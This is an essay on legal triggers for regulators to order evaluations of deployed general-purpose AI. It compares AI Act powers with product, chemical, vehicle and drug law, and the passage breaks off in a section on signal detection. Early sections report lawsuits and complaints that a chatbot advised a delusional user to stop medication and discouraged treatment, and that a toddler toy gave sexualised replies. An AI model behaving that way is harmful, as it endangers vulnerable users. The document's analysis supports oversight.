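# When a Regulator Should Order an Evaluation of a Deployed General-Purpose AI System

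## What an evaluation order is and how it differs from approval before sale

An evaluation order is a binding decision by a public authority to have a product tested, or to make a company give others access to test it. Regulators of cars, chemicals, medicines and consumer goods can have products tested after they go on sale if they have grounds to suspect harm. Such checks are called market surveillance. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a comparable power over general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products, including chatbots. The Commission's AI Office exercises this power under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence.

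Reports from individual users are often the events that might lead to an order. In March 2025 a woman in Utah told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication during a delusional breakdown. Gizmodo later published the complaint. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, alleging that the chatbot had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI says it does not intend the chatbot to replace medical professionals. Another man sued that autumn, alleging that ChatGPT had instructed him on drug dosages and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading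 to mental health crisis*.

Suppose an authority holds a few dozen reports like these about one widely used chatbot. It can wait for more, ask the company what it knows, have the chatbot tested, or restrict it immediately. Waiting leaves users exposed if the reports are right. But if they describe rare or misremembered conversations, a restriction takes a useful product away from millions of people for little gain. The authority can question the company or have the chatbot tested to find out whether the reports are right, though the chatbot normally stays on sale in the meantime.

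### The sequence of regulatory steps

These choices form a sequence: monitoring, a request for information, an evaluation order, a corrective measure and a fine. Each step tends to place a greater burden on the company and require the authority to show more. The AI Act has a version of each step.

Monitoring means reading complaints, press reports and research, and trying the product as any customer could. It places almost no burden on the company, and the authority doesn't have to justify it. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that consumer complaints help the agency decide where to direct its investigators. But the complaints are of poor quality. FedScoop found that the FTC's file of AI complaints also included some about throttled capacity and missing customer support, and others from people who had confused crypto services with Elon Musk's company xAI. The law also requires companies to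 report some information. Under Article 75 in the European Commission's current text of the Act, providers of certain high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents, events that cause grave harm, to the AI Office.

The AI Office usually talks to the provider, the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market, before using any formal power. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. A dialogue takes some of the provider's staff time and may require some candour.

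A request for information has legal force. Under *Article 91*, the Commission may demand the documentation that a model's provider has drawn up under the Act, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline, but it does not have to show that anything has gone wrong. For finished AI products, *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the AI Office choose between two kinds of request. A company may decline to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. The company must answer a request made by formal decision, but can challenge it before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

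Answering can still be a large job. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), published by the news site Axios, reports that the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays an unnamed source's account that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. But documents contain only what somebody at the company has already found out. If the provider never tested how its chatbot responds to a delusional user several hundred messages into a conversation, the regulator can't learn that from the provider's files.

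An evaluation order can fill that gap. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. It must first consult the Board, a body of member-state representatives. It must also give the provider its reasons, but it does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, since the evaluation is meant to establish that. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, adds that the decision must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline for access, and that the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. The Act calls this a "request" for access, but it is effectively an order because a provider that fails to comply risks a fine.

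An evaluation takes up some of the provider's engineering time and computing capacity. The provider may also have to give outsiders access to confidential material, including source code and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Publicity may also harm the provider if customers treat news of an evaluation as a finding against the system.

Corrective measures are orders to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a product, and they can cost a company far more than a test. Article 93 allows the Commission to require measures "where necessary and appropriate". To require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has produced "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not explicitly require an evaluation before the Commission orders a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but a withdrawal order without test results would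 presumably be harder to defend in court. A provider can sometimes avoid having a measure imposed by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

Fines come last in the sequence and require the most from the Commission. Under *Article 101*, it must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply, for which the implementing regulation allows at least 21 days. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

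An authority can skip some of these steps. It can fine a provider for withholding documents or access without showing that the provider's model is unsafe. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, where there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety. To do this, the Commission needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that holds up on a first look at the evidence. A few dozen unverified complaints about a chatbot would probably not support such a finding, but they might well justify questions, and perhaps a test.

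### Approval before sale, routine audit and evaluation on suspicion

Where the law requires approval before sale, a company may not sell its product until the product has passed. The AI Act requires this for some high-risk AI systems, which are systems whose uses the Act treats as especially sensitive. Article 75 makes the AI Office responsible for testing certain of these systems before they reach the market. The Commission entrusts the tests to notified bodies, which are officially recognised product testers, and the provider pays their fees. Every product in the category goes through the same procedure, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

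General-purpose models do not need approval before sale in the European Union, although providers of the most advanced ones must notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks. Whether testing happens before or after sale matters most when the evidence is unclear. An inconclusive test before sale keeps the product off the market and the company loses sales, whereas a product already on sale normally stays available and its users bear the risk.

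A routine audit also needs no suspicion, since it falls due on a schedule or at a fixed point in a product's life. Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that policymakers have called for independent audits and impact assessments in laws ranging from the AI Act to New York City's local rules. Competitors face the same audits, and being audited does not imply wrongdoing. The weakness of audits is that an auditor with a standard checklist looks for the problems that the checklist's writers foresaw.

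An evaluation on suspicion starts from a particular allegation, for example that a chatbot tells distressed users to stop their medication. Testers can design the evaluation around that allegation, using long conversations, users who describe delusions, and questions about named drugs. But the authority has to justify singling out one company. The legal condition it must meet before acting is called the trigger. The trigger is often some form of reasonable suspicion, which means fact-based grounds, short of proof, to suspect harm or a breach. The wording varies by statute.

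Regulators would still need evaluation orders even if they approved products before sale, because users put general-purpose products to uses that nobody tried beforehand, and providers keep changing the products after release.

### Who carries out the test

An authority can test the product with its own staff, which lets it control the questions and the method and see the raw results. But it needs people who can examine a frontier AI model, and it competes for them with the companies it supervises.

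The authority can instead appoint an outside expert to work on its behalf. Independence is difficult to ensure because many of the people who know these models best have worked for or with their developers. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts between the expert and a provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare interests and protect confidential information. The provider may object to an expert if it gives reasons, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection plainly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

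The authority can instead require the company to commission a test and hand over the report. This saves the authority staff time and money, and the testers may get working access sooner because the company is their client, but that also gives them a motive to please it. The reliability of the results then depends heavily on whether the authority approves the tester and the test plan in advance and can see the underlying data. Article 92 covers tests by the AI Office and by experts the Commission appoints, but it contains no power to make a provider commission one.

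### Models and systems

*UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Amazon was removing from sale a plush chatbot bunny, marketed for toddlers, that had given sexualised replies to questions. Suppose the toymaker had built the bunny on another company's general-purpose model. The model is the trained component that turns a question into an answer. The system is the whole talking bunny, including the toymaker's instructions to the model, any filters on its replies, the tools it can use and the voice interface.

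Suppose a tester asks the model alone questions about sex and gets frank, accurate answers. The model passes, because those answers would be right for a health information service. If the bunny gives the same answers to a two-year-old, the product fails, even though the model is the same. Testing the model alone would also not reveal whether the toymaker had left out a filter or instructed the model to play along with whatever the child said.

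Wang and colleagues explain why the gap is wider for general-purpose AI than for older kinds. A system that predicts whether borrowers will repay has one task, so testers can run it on past cases it was not trained on and compare its predictions with what happened. A general-purpose model has no single task, so testers use benchmarks, which are sets of sample problems, often multiple-choice, meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between those abilities and performance on specific real-world tasks "often quite tenuous", and recommend that regulators target uses and impacts rather than models.

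That argument is strong for the bunny and for medical advice, where the harm depends on who is asking and in what setting, but weaker for dangers that come from the model itself. If a model can give competent help with building a weapon, every product built on it may inherit that ability. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* reproduces, covers risks that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into other companies' products. A product may also pass an evaluation that its underlying model would fail. A chatbot's filter may block dangerous answers that the model still produces, and another company's product may use the same model without the filter.

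An authority therefore has to decide whether to examine the model or the system. The choice also affects who supervises. When one company makes both, as with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises both, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most systems that other companies build on the model.

### Four questions for the authority

To decide about the chatbot, the authority has to settle how much suspicion justifies ordering an evaluation. Too low a threshold lets any competitor with a grievance set off an expensive test, while too high a threshold delays the order until after the harm. The authority also has to settle what evidence can establish that suspicion, because a complaint, a lawsuit and a repeatable experiment should not carry the same weight. Somebody has to pay for the test, even when the product turns out to be safe.

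The regulator still has to decide which version to test. A version is one fixed combination of model weights, instructions, tools, filters and settings, and a provider can change any of them overnight without telling its users. OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT since the woman in Utah complained in March 2025, so a test of today's chatbot would examine a different product from the one her son was using.

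## How strong a suspicion product-safety law requires

In much of Europe, an authority can test an ordinary consumer product without suspecting a problem. An inspector can buy the product in a shop and send it to a laboratory. Suspicion matters when the authority wants the company to do something, such as run a study or stop selling the product. Legislatures have described the necessary suspicion in very different words. German law used to require "founded suspicion", US chemicals law requires a finding that a substance "may present an unreasonable risk", and US medicines law requires "new safety information". The laws also differ on whether an authority that meets the threshold may act or must act.

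### Checks without suspicion in the European Union

Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 sets the rules for market surveillance under about 70 EU product laws, including those on toys and machinery. Article 11 requires national authorities to carry out appropriate checks on products, including document checks and, where appropriate, laboratory tests on samples. The authorities choose what to check according to risk, taking account of consumer complaints and a company's past record. A complaint can therefore give a product higher priority, but an authority may also test a product that nobody has complained about.

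A German amendment in force since 19 February 2026, the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Produktsicherheitsgesetzes und weiterer produktsicherheitsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), sets each state a guideline of 0.5 product samples per 1,000 inhabitants a year. A state of ten million people should therefore take about 5,000 samples a year. Having a product sampled does not imply that the company is under suspicion.

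Article 14 lists the minimum powers that member states must give their authorities (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024). Inspectors can open investigations on their own initiative, visit premises unannounced, and buy samples "under a cover identity" and reverse-engineer them. None of these powers requires prior suspicion. Authorities may take samples "to identify non-compliance and to obtain evidence", so they can test a product to find out whether it complies.

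The authority must instead use its powers in proportion to the actual or potential harm. It can demand access to a product's embedded software only as far as necessary to assess compliance. It can have online content removed only where "no other effective means are available to eliminate a serious risk". Member states may also require their authorities to apply to a court before using a power.

The authority needs more than this to restrict a product. Under Article 16, it must act if a product, in its intended or reasonably foreseeable use, "is liable to compromise the health or safety of users" or breaks the applicable rules. "Liable to" requires a finding about the product itself, even if nobody has been hurt. After making that finding, the authority must "without delay" require the company to correct the problem. It can choose the remedy, from a warning label to a recall. If the company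 does nothing, the authority must ensure that the product is restricted, banned, withdrawn or recalled.

Under Article 19, authorities must either ensure that a product presenting a serious risk is withdrawn or recalled, if nothing else would eliminate the risk, or prohibit its sale. They must base the decision on a risk assessment that considers the nature of the hazard and its likelihood. The existence of a safer competing product does not count as a reason.

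Article 18 gives a company procedural rights against all such decisions. Any measure, decision or order must state "the exact grounds on which it is based", and the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond first. In an urgent case the authority can act immediately, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. These rights presumably do not apply to an anonymous purchase, because it is not a decision addressed to anyone. A demand for software or test data is presumably covered, so the authority would have to say why it wants them even though it need not suspect a breach.

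An authority that needs help from another country must also justify its request more fully. It may ask its counterpart for information only after making all appropriate efforts to get it, and the counterpart can refuse if the request does not sufficiently show that the information is necessary. These limits matter for products whose makers keep their technical files in a single member state.

### Germany's founded suspicion

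Until July 2021, section 26 of Germany's Product Safety Act obliged authorities to take the necessary measures when they had a *begründeter Verdacht*, or founded suspicion, that a product did not meet the requirements. "Founded" meant that an authority had to be able to point to facts, such as an accident report or a failed test of the same model elsewhere.

The Act then listed nine measures that the authority was "in particular" empowered to take. One was to order an examination of the product by a notified body, a body authorised to award the German GS safety mark, or another equally suitable body. Another was to ban sales for as long as the examination strictly required. An authority could combine the two so that a suspected product could not be sold until the results came in, whereas a product usually stays on sale during an evaluation.

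The same founded suspicion also allowed authorities to issue a warning, ban sales or order a recall. They therefore had to choose between testing and these harsher measures mainly by asking which was necessary. A weakly supported suspicion would seldom have made a recall necessary when a laboratory could settle the matter in a few weeks. For serious risks, the Act required a recall, withdrawal or ban after a risk assessment.

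The wording required an authority with a founded suspicion to act but let it choose the measure. An official who had good evidence and took no measure was therefore breaking the law, while a manufacturer could challenge the choice of measure or argue that the suspicion had no foundation.

In 2021 Germany rewrote these rules to fit the EU Regulation. The Product Safety Act, as reproduced by Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg (2022), no longer contains the founded-suspicion clause or the power to order an outside test of a product. Market surveillance moved to a separate Market Surveillance Act on 16 July 2021, as Gewerbeaufsicht Niedersachsen's *Kurzinformation Rechtsänderung (KIR) Nr. 94* explains. The bill for that act, the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Marktüberwachung* (2021), gives authorities the powers in Article 14 of the Regulation and extends the duties in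 Article 16 to products that only national law covers. It allows inspectors to take samples only where doing so is proportionate. The 2026 amendment did not restore the founded-suspicion clause.

The change made little difference to the authorities' own testing, because the old Act already had them check random samples without any suspicion, in a laboratory where appropriate. But they lost an express power to make a company submit its product to an approved laboratory. Article 14 lets inspectors take the product and examine it themselves, which works well for a toaster but less well for a product that only the manufacturer has the equipment to test.

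Germany's current Product Safety Act still requires suspicion in one provision. The Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health assesses the risk of an individual product when there are *hinreichende Anhaltspunkte* (sufficient indications) of an immediate danger or a serious risk. It does so in agreement with the surveillance authorities, then tells them and the company the result.

Austrian law attaches different consequences to similar wording. Under the Product Safety Act of 2004 (2018 version, JUSLINE, *§ 15 PSG 2004 Vorläufige Maßnahmen zur Gefahrenabwehr*), inspectors can seize a product or ban its sale provisionally, without any prior procedure, if they have a founded suspicion of serious danger to life or health or if an accredited laboratory has established such a danger. An Austrian law on construction products, also on JUSLINE, requires the authority to arrange a check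 without delay when it has "clear indications" that a product breaches ecodesign rules, but lets the authority choose how to test it.

### From complaint to recall in US road safety

The statute governing the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, sets no threshold of suspicion for opening an inquiry. It lets the agency conduct any inspection or investigation "that may be necessary to enforce" the law. NHTSA has filled this gap with an internal procedure in which each stage takes more resources and requires better evidence than the one before.

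Staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Office of Defects Investigation first screen the tens of thousands of complaints that vehicle owners file each year, along with the data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims that manufacturers must submit. They look for a pattern in a particular model and consider how often a failure occurs and how badly it could hurt someone. A few reports of steering that locks at speed will therefore attract more attention than a hundred about a rattling door.

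If the pattern looks plausible, the office opens a preliminary evaluation to find out whether it is real. It sends the manufacturer a detailed information request, typically for complaints, crash reports, warranty claims, design changes and the company's own view of the problem. Many cases end at this stage. If the evidence holds up, the office upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which investigators inspect vehicles, survey owners and run tests, often at the agency's test centre in Ohio. NHTSA therefore usually starts physical testing only after it has heard from the company.

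NHTSA can then ask the manufacturer to recall the vehicles, and most manufacturers agree at or before this point. To force a recall, the agency must make an initial decision that there is a safety defect, let the manufacturer present information and arguments, and make a final decision. It must then order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect.

If the manufacturer still refuses, the government has to prove its case in court. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had to show a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number. Even at this stage, which requires the most proof, the government did not have to explain the engineering cause.

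NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in August 2021 after identifying 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance had struck vehicles or other objects at emergency scenes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to update their software, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. Eleven crashes among hundreds of thousands of cars were enough for NHTSA to open an inquiry, but the recall came after more than two years of further work.

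### Chemicals that "may present an unreasonable risk"

Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act comes closest to an evaluation order in the strict sense, because it lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make companies test their own chemicals. Under its main route, the EPA must find that making, distributing, using or disposing of a substance "may present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment", that existing information is insufficient to determine or predict the effects, and that testing is necessary to fill the gap. If it makes all three findings, it must require testing. Until 2016 it could do so only by adopting a formal rule after public notice and comment. Congress then let the EPA issue orders as well, which is much quicker.

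The section can also require testing without any sign of toxicity. If companies produce a substance in substantial quantities, and either many people may be exposed to it or a great deal of it may enter the environment, the EPA must require testing by rule where information is insufficient and testing is necessary. The rationale is that ignorance about a very widely used substance is a problem in itself. A regulator could make the same argument about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

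In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), the D.C. Circuit had to decide how much suspicion "may present" requires. The case concerned an EPA rule that required manufacturers of 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a chemical used to make other products, to test it for several effects, including harm to developing offspring. The agency had no proof that the acid had injured anyone. It relied partly on the effects of structurally similar chemicals, and it inferred from how factories handled the acid that workers sometimes got it on their skin.

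The industry argued that the EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. It also disputed the exposure, pointing out that workers wore gloves. The court sided with the EPA, holding that the agency needs a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that people are exposed to the substance and that it is toxic enough, at that level of exposure, to present an unreasonable risk. The EPA can meet this standard even when the probability of such a risk is well below 50%.

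The court also explained that the EPA may infer exposure from the circumstances in which companies make and use a chemical. Industry evidence against that inference defeats the agency's suspicion only if it reduces the likelihood of exposure to something merely theoretical or speculative. Gloves made contact with the acid less likely, but they did not rule it out. Even rare or one-off exposure can justify a test if there is also a more than theoretical reason to think that so small an exposure could do harm.

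The structure of the Act supports this reading. To restrict a chemical under section 6, the EPA must determine that it "presents" an unreasonable risk, a standard that omits the word "may." If section 4 also required a probable risk, the agency would need much of the evidence for a restriction before it could order the test meant to provide that evidence.

Even the lower threshold can be hard to meet, and a rule that requires evidence before testing favours products that nobody has studied. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce when it began reviewing them in 1979. This was partly because rule-making was slow, and partly because the EPA needed some data about a chemical to justify asking for more and had almost none for many chemicals.

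In March 2022 the EPA used the quicker procedure to order manufacturers of 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a solvent and industrial raw material, to test its effects on bird reproduction. The Vinyl Institute, a trade association, challenged the order. In *Vinyl Institute v. EPA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit struck it down and sent the matter back to the agency.

The EPA already suspected the chemical when it ordered the bird test. In 2019 it had designated the chemical a high priority for a full risk evaluation, a step that requires concluding that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. The agency ordered the test under a separate power in section 4, which lets it require new information that is "necessary" for such an evaluation without making a fresh finding of possible risk. But the Act does require the EPA to identify the need for the information, describe how it used the information reasonably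 available to it, and explain any decision to test on vertebrate animals.

The court found that the EPA had not provided substantial evidence that it had met those requirements. The agency relied on a non-public part of the record, which the court would not accept as a substitute for the justification that the Act requires. The court also refused to consider information that the Vinyl Institute had sent to the EPA after the order, so both sides had to argue from the information the agency had when it issued the order.

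The two cases are consistent. The agency won in 1988 because a modest suspicion was enough, and it lost in 2024 because it had not properly shown why it needed a particular test. An authority worried about a chatbot's advice on medication might therefore have ample grounds for concern and still lose in court if it ordered a broad examination of the model's coding ability, or if it could already answer its question from the provider's existing results.

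### Medicines and medical devices

US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require studies of medicines it has already approved. Congress added this power in 2007 as section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, after safety problems with widely used drugs such as the painkiller Vioxx. The FDA may require a study to assess a known serious risk, to assess "signals of serious risk", or to identify an unexpected serious risk when available data indicate there could be one.

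If a drug is already on the market, the FDA can require a study "only if" it "becomes aware of new safety information". That information can come from trials, reports of side effects, published research or the agency's own monitoring, and it can be a new analysis of old data. It must concern a serious risk, so a cluster of reports of mild headaches would not qualify. The FDA does not have to show that the drug caused the reported harm, because the study is meant to investigate that.

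The Act sets a low threshold of suspicion, but it also requires the FDA to use the least burdensome method that can answer the question. The FDA may require a study only after determining that side-effect reports and its monitoring system will not be sufficient. It may require a clinical trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments, only after determining that a less demanding study will not be sufficient.

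In 2015, for example, after studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether testosterone products raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, the FDA required the manufacturers to run a clinical trial. The trial enrolled more than 5,000 men. Its results, published in 2023, showed that testosterone was no worse than a placebo for major cardiac events in the men studied, but those taking it had more cases of some other problems, including irregular heartbeat. Patients waited eight years for the answer while the products stayed on sale, but an immediate withdrawal would have been based on a fear that the trial largely failed to confirm.

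The FDA can normally withdraw a drug's approval on safety grounds only after offering the company a hearing and finding that experience, tests or other scientific data "show" that the drug is unsafe under its approved conditions of use. If the danger is imminent, the health secretary can suspend the approval first and hold the hearing afterwards.

The FDA can order a manufacturer to monitor a medical device after it goes on sale even if nobody has reported a problem. Section 522 of the same Act allows this for moderate- or high-risk devices whose failure "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", such as pacemakers. The FDA may also order monitoring of devices that it expects many children to use, implants meant to stay in the body for more than a year, and life-supporting devices used outside hospitals and similar facilities.

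In practice the FDA often uses section 522 when a concern has arisen. In 2012, after reports of serious complications, it ordered dozens of manufacturers to study surgical mesh implanted through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse. Most stopped selling the mesh instead of doing the studies. For a small manufacturer, an order to produce evidence can have the same result as a ban. In 2019 the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling the mesh for this use because they had not shown that it was reasonably safe and effective.

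The FDA needs stronger grounds to order a device off the market immediately. It must find "a reasonable probability" that the device would cause serious harm or death, and it must then order the company to stop distributing it. To order monitoring under section 522, the FDA must find that serious harm would be likely if the device failed, but not that the device is likely to cause such harm.

### Precaution and the hypothetical risk

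EU law requires a minimum level of suspicion even when authorities invoke the precautionary principle, which allows them to act against a serious risk before the science is settled. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (T-13/99), decided in 2002 by the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court). Farmers had been adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The Council of the European Union banned this use in 1998 because it feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related human medicines less effective.

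Pfizer argued that nobody had proved that this happened. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health. The court still upheld the ban. It held that the authorities did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent, but could not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture without scientific support. The scientific data available at the time had to provide adequate evidence of the risk, but not proof. The authorities could depart from their committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons of comparable weight.

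The *Pfizer* rule resembles the D.C. Circuit's "more than theoretical" test, but it governed when an institution could ban a product, not when an agency could ask for more evidence. The European court did not require proof of harm even for a ban, so it is hard to argue that a European authority should need conclusive evidence of harm before it orders a test. The court did require a thorough scientific risk assessment before the ban, however, and a test is one way to provide it.

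### May act or must act

A duty to act makes inaction unlawful, at least formally. It protects the public against an authority that is timid, short of money or too close to the industry. Discretion lets an authority spend its limited testing budget where the danger is greatest, and it reduces the risk that organised complainants will set its priorities.

The difference often depends on who decides whether the threshold has been reached. The EPA must require testing once it has made the findings in section 4, but it makes those findings itself. If it never examines a chemical, its duty to require testing never arises, which helps explain why there were fewer than 200 tests even though the statute uses the word "shall".

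A duty is stronger if outsiders can enforce it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone may petition the EPA to require testing. The agency has 90 days to respond. If it refuses, the petitioner can sue and try to prove that the conditions for testing exist. Anyone may also petition NHTSA to open a defect investigation. NHTSA has 120 days to respond and must publish its reasons if it refuses, but in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988) the D.C. Circuit held that courts could not review such a refusal.

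Legislatures have usually let the authority decide whether to test, and required it to act once it has found a danger. The FDA may require a drug study, and NHTSA may open an investigation. But NHTSA must order a remedy after making a final decision that a defect exists, and EU authorities must act on an unsafe product. Section 4 and the Austrian rule on construction products are exceptions, because they require the authority to have a product tested when there are certain indications.

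### The triggers in order

The table runs from laws that require no suspicion to laws that require proof. The order of neighbouring rows is approximate, because some laws set a threshold for the likelihood of harm, some for its severity, and some for the quality of the evidence.

| What the authority needs | Law | Who decides | May or must | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suspicion | EU Regulation 2019/1020, Articles 11 and 14 | National authority | Must run checks; may choose the products | Document checks, sampling, laboratory tests |
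| Serious consequences if the device fails | US section 522 | FDA | May | Monitoring study by the manufacturer |
| Large production and substantial exposure or release | US Toxic Substances Control Act, section 4 | EPA | Must, if information is insufficient and testing necessary | Testing by the manufacturer |
| A plausible pattern of failures | NHTSA's internal procedure | NHTSA | May | Preliminary evaluation, then engineering analysis |
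| A more than theoretical basis for suspecting an unreasonable risk | US Toxic Substances Control Act, section 4 | EPA | Must, if information is insufficient and testing necessary | Testing by the manufacturer |
| New safety information about a serious risk | US section 505(o)(3) | FDA | May | Study or clinical trial by the manufacturer |
| Founded suspicion of a breach | German Product Safety Act, until 2021 | State authority | Must act; may choose the measure | Test by an approved body, sales ban during the test, harsher measures |
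| Adequate scientific support, short of proof | EU precautionary principle, *Pfizer* | EU institutions | May | Restriction or ban |
| Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | US device law | FDA | Must | Order to stop distribution |
| Finding that a product is liable to endanger users or breaks the rules | EU Regulation 2019/1020, Article 16 | National authority | Must | Corrective action, up to recall |
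| Final decision that a safety defect exists, with proof in court if the manufacturer refuses | US vehicle-safety law | NHTSA, then a court | Must | Recall and remedy |

The powers to test a product are mostly in the upper half, and the powers to remove one are in the lower half. The main reason is that authorities use test results to decide whether to remove a product. If they had to prove a danger before testing for it, they could order tests only when they no longer needed them.

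Recalling a safe product can also do more harm than testing one. If an authority orders a test of a safe product, the company loses some time and money, but customers can keep using the product. If the authority recalls it, patients may lose a medicine that worked, and the manufacturer may never win back its market. A good test result can clear a suspected product, as the testosterone trial partly did, whereas a recall leaves the suspicion unresolved unless someone does the research afterwards.

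This argument is weaker when the test is a heavy burden. The mesh manufacturers left the market rather than do the studies, and a sales ban during testing, as Germany allowed, hurts a company before anyone has established a fault. Legislatures have mostly responded by requiring the authority to justify the test, without requiring much stronger suspicion. The FDA must first rule out less burdensome methods, and the EPA must explain what it already knows and why that is not enough. The burden also depends on who pays for the test, which varies widely between these laws.

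The few dozen complaints about a chatbot would probably not support a recall under any of these laws. But they might well provide a more than theoretical basis for suspicion, particularly if officials could reproduce some of the dangerous answers with an ordinary account. The authority would then have to explain what it would learn from its test and why it could not learn this from the provider's own records.

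## What evidence can justify an order

Laws that require suspicion before a test seldom specify what evidence is enough to establish it. Authorities assemble that evidence from complaints, company reports, insiders, researchers, other regulators and their own tests. Each of these sources can mislead in its own way, so an authority learns more when two different kinds of source agree than when it collects more evidence of the same kind. The sources have to be independent, though, because a complaint, a lawsuit and a newspaper article may all describe the same conversation.

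### User complaints

A complaint can reveal a harm that nobody thought to test for. For example, a woman in Utah complained about a chatbot's advice to someone having a delusional breakdown, a situation that a standard set of medical questions would not cover.

Complaints often leave out what the user typed. A screenshot of a chatbot's last reply doesn't show the hour of role play that may have led up to it. Complaints also can't show how often a problem occurs, because satisfied users rarely write to a regulator. An official who wants to rely on a complaint should ask for the whole conversation, exported from the user's account, and for medical records if the user reports an injury.

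Under Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, anyone with "grounds to consider" that somebody has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance, but the article does not oblige it to investigate. For systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose developer also made the model, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* describes a form that asks for the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. Supporting documents are optional. Complainants must identify themselves, and the AI Office needs their consent to pass the complaint to a national authority.

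The complaint must allege a breach of the Act, and bad medical advice is not automatically a breach. The user might argue that the chatbot harmfully exploited a vulnerability, a practice that the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as prohibited. The form does not accept complaints that a model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models.

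### How medicines regulators find signals in voluntary reports

Medicines regulators have long had to work with poor-quality reports of suspected side effects. Doctors and patients send these in, mostly voluntarily, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Regulators therefore can't calculate how often a drug causes harm, but they can check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug.

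The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It is a product's share of reports naming a given harm, divided by the same share for all other products. Suppose a regulator has 4,000 reports about a new drug, of which 12 mention liver failure. It has 100,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 60 mention liver failure. Then:

PRR = (12 / 4,000) / (60 / 100,000) = 0.003 / 0.0006 = 5

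Liver failure is five times as common among reports about the new drug as among reports about the others. If it were equally common in both groups, the regulator would expect two or three such reports about the new drug instead of 12.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed a screening rule in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. A signal needs at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected by chance, and a single comparison reaches 4 by chance a little less than one time in 20. The liver example has a chi-squared value of about 32, so it passes easily. Evans and colleagues compared each drug with all drugs in the database, including the drug itself. Using that comparison in the liver example would lower the ratio from 5 to about 4.3.

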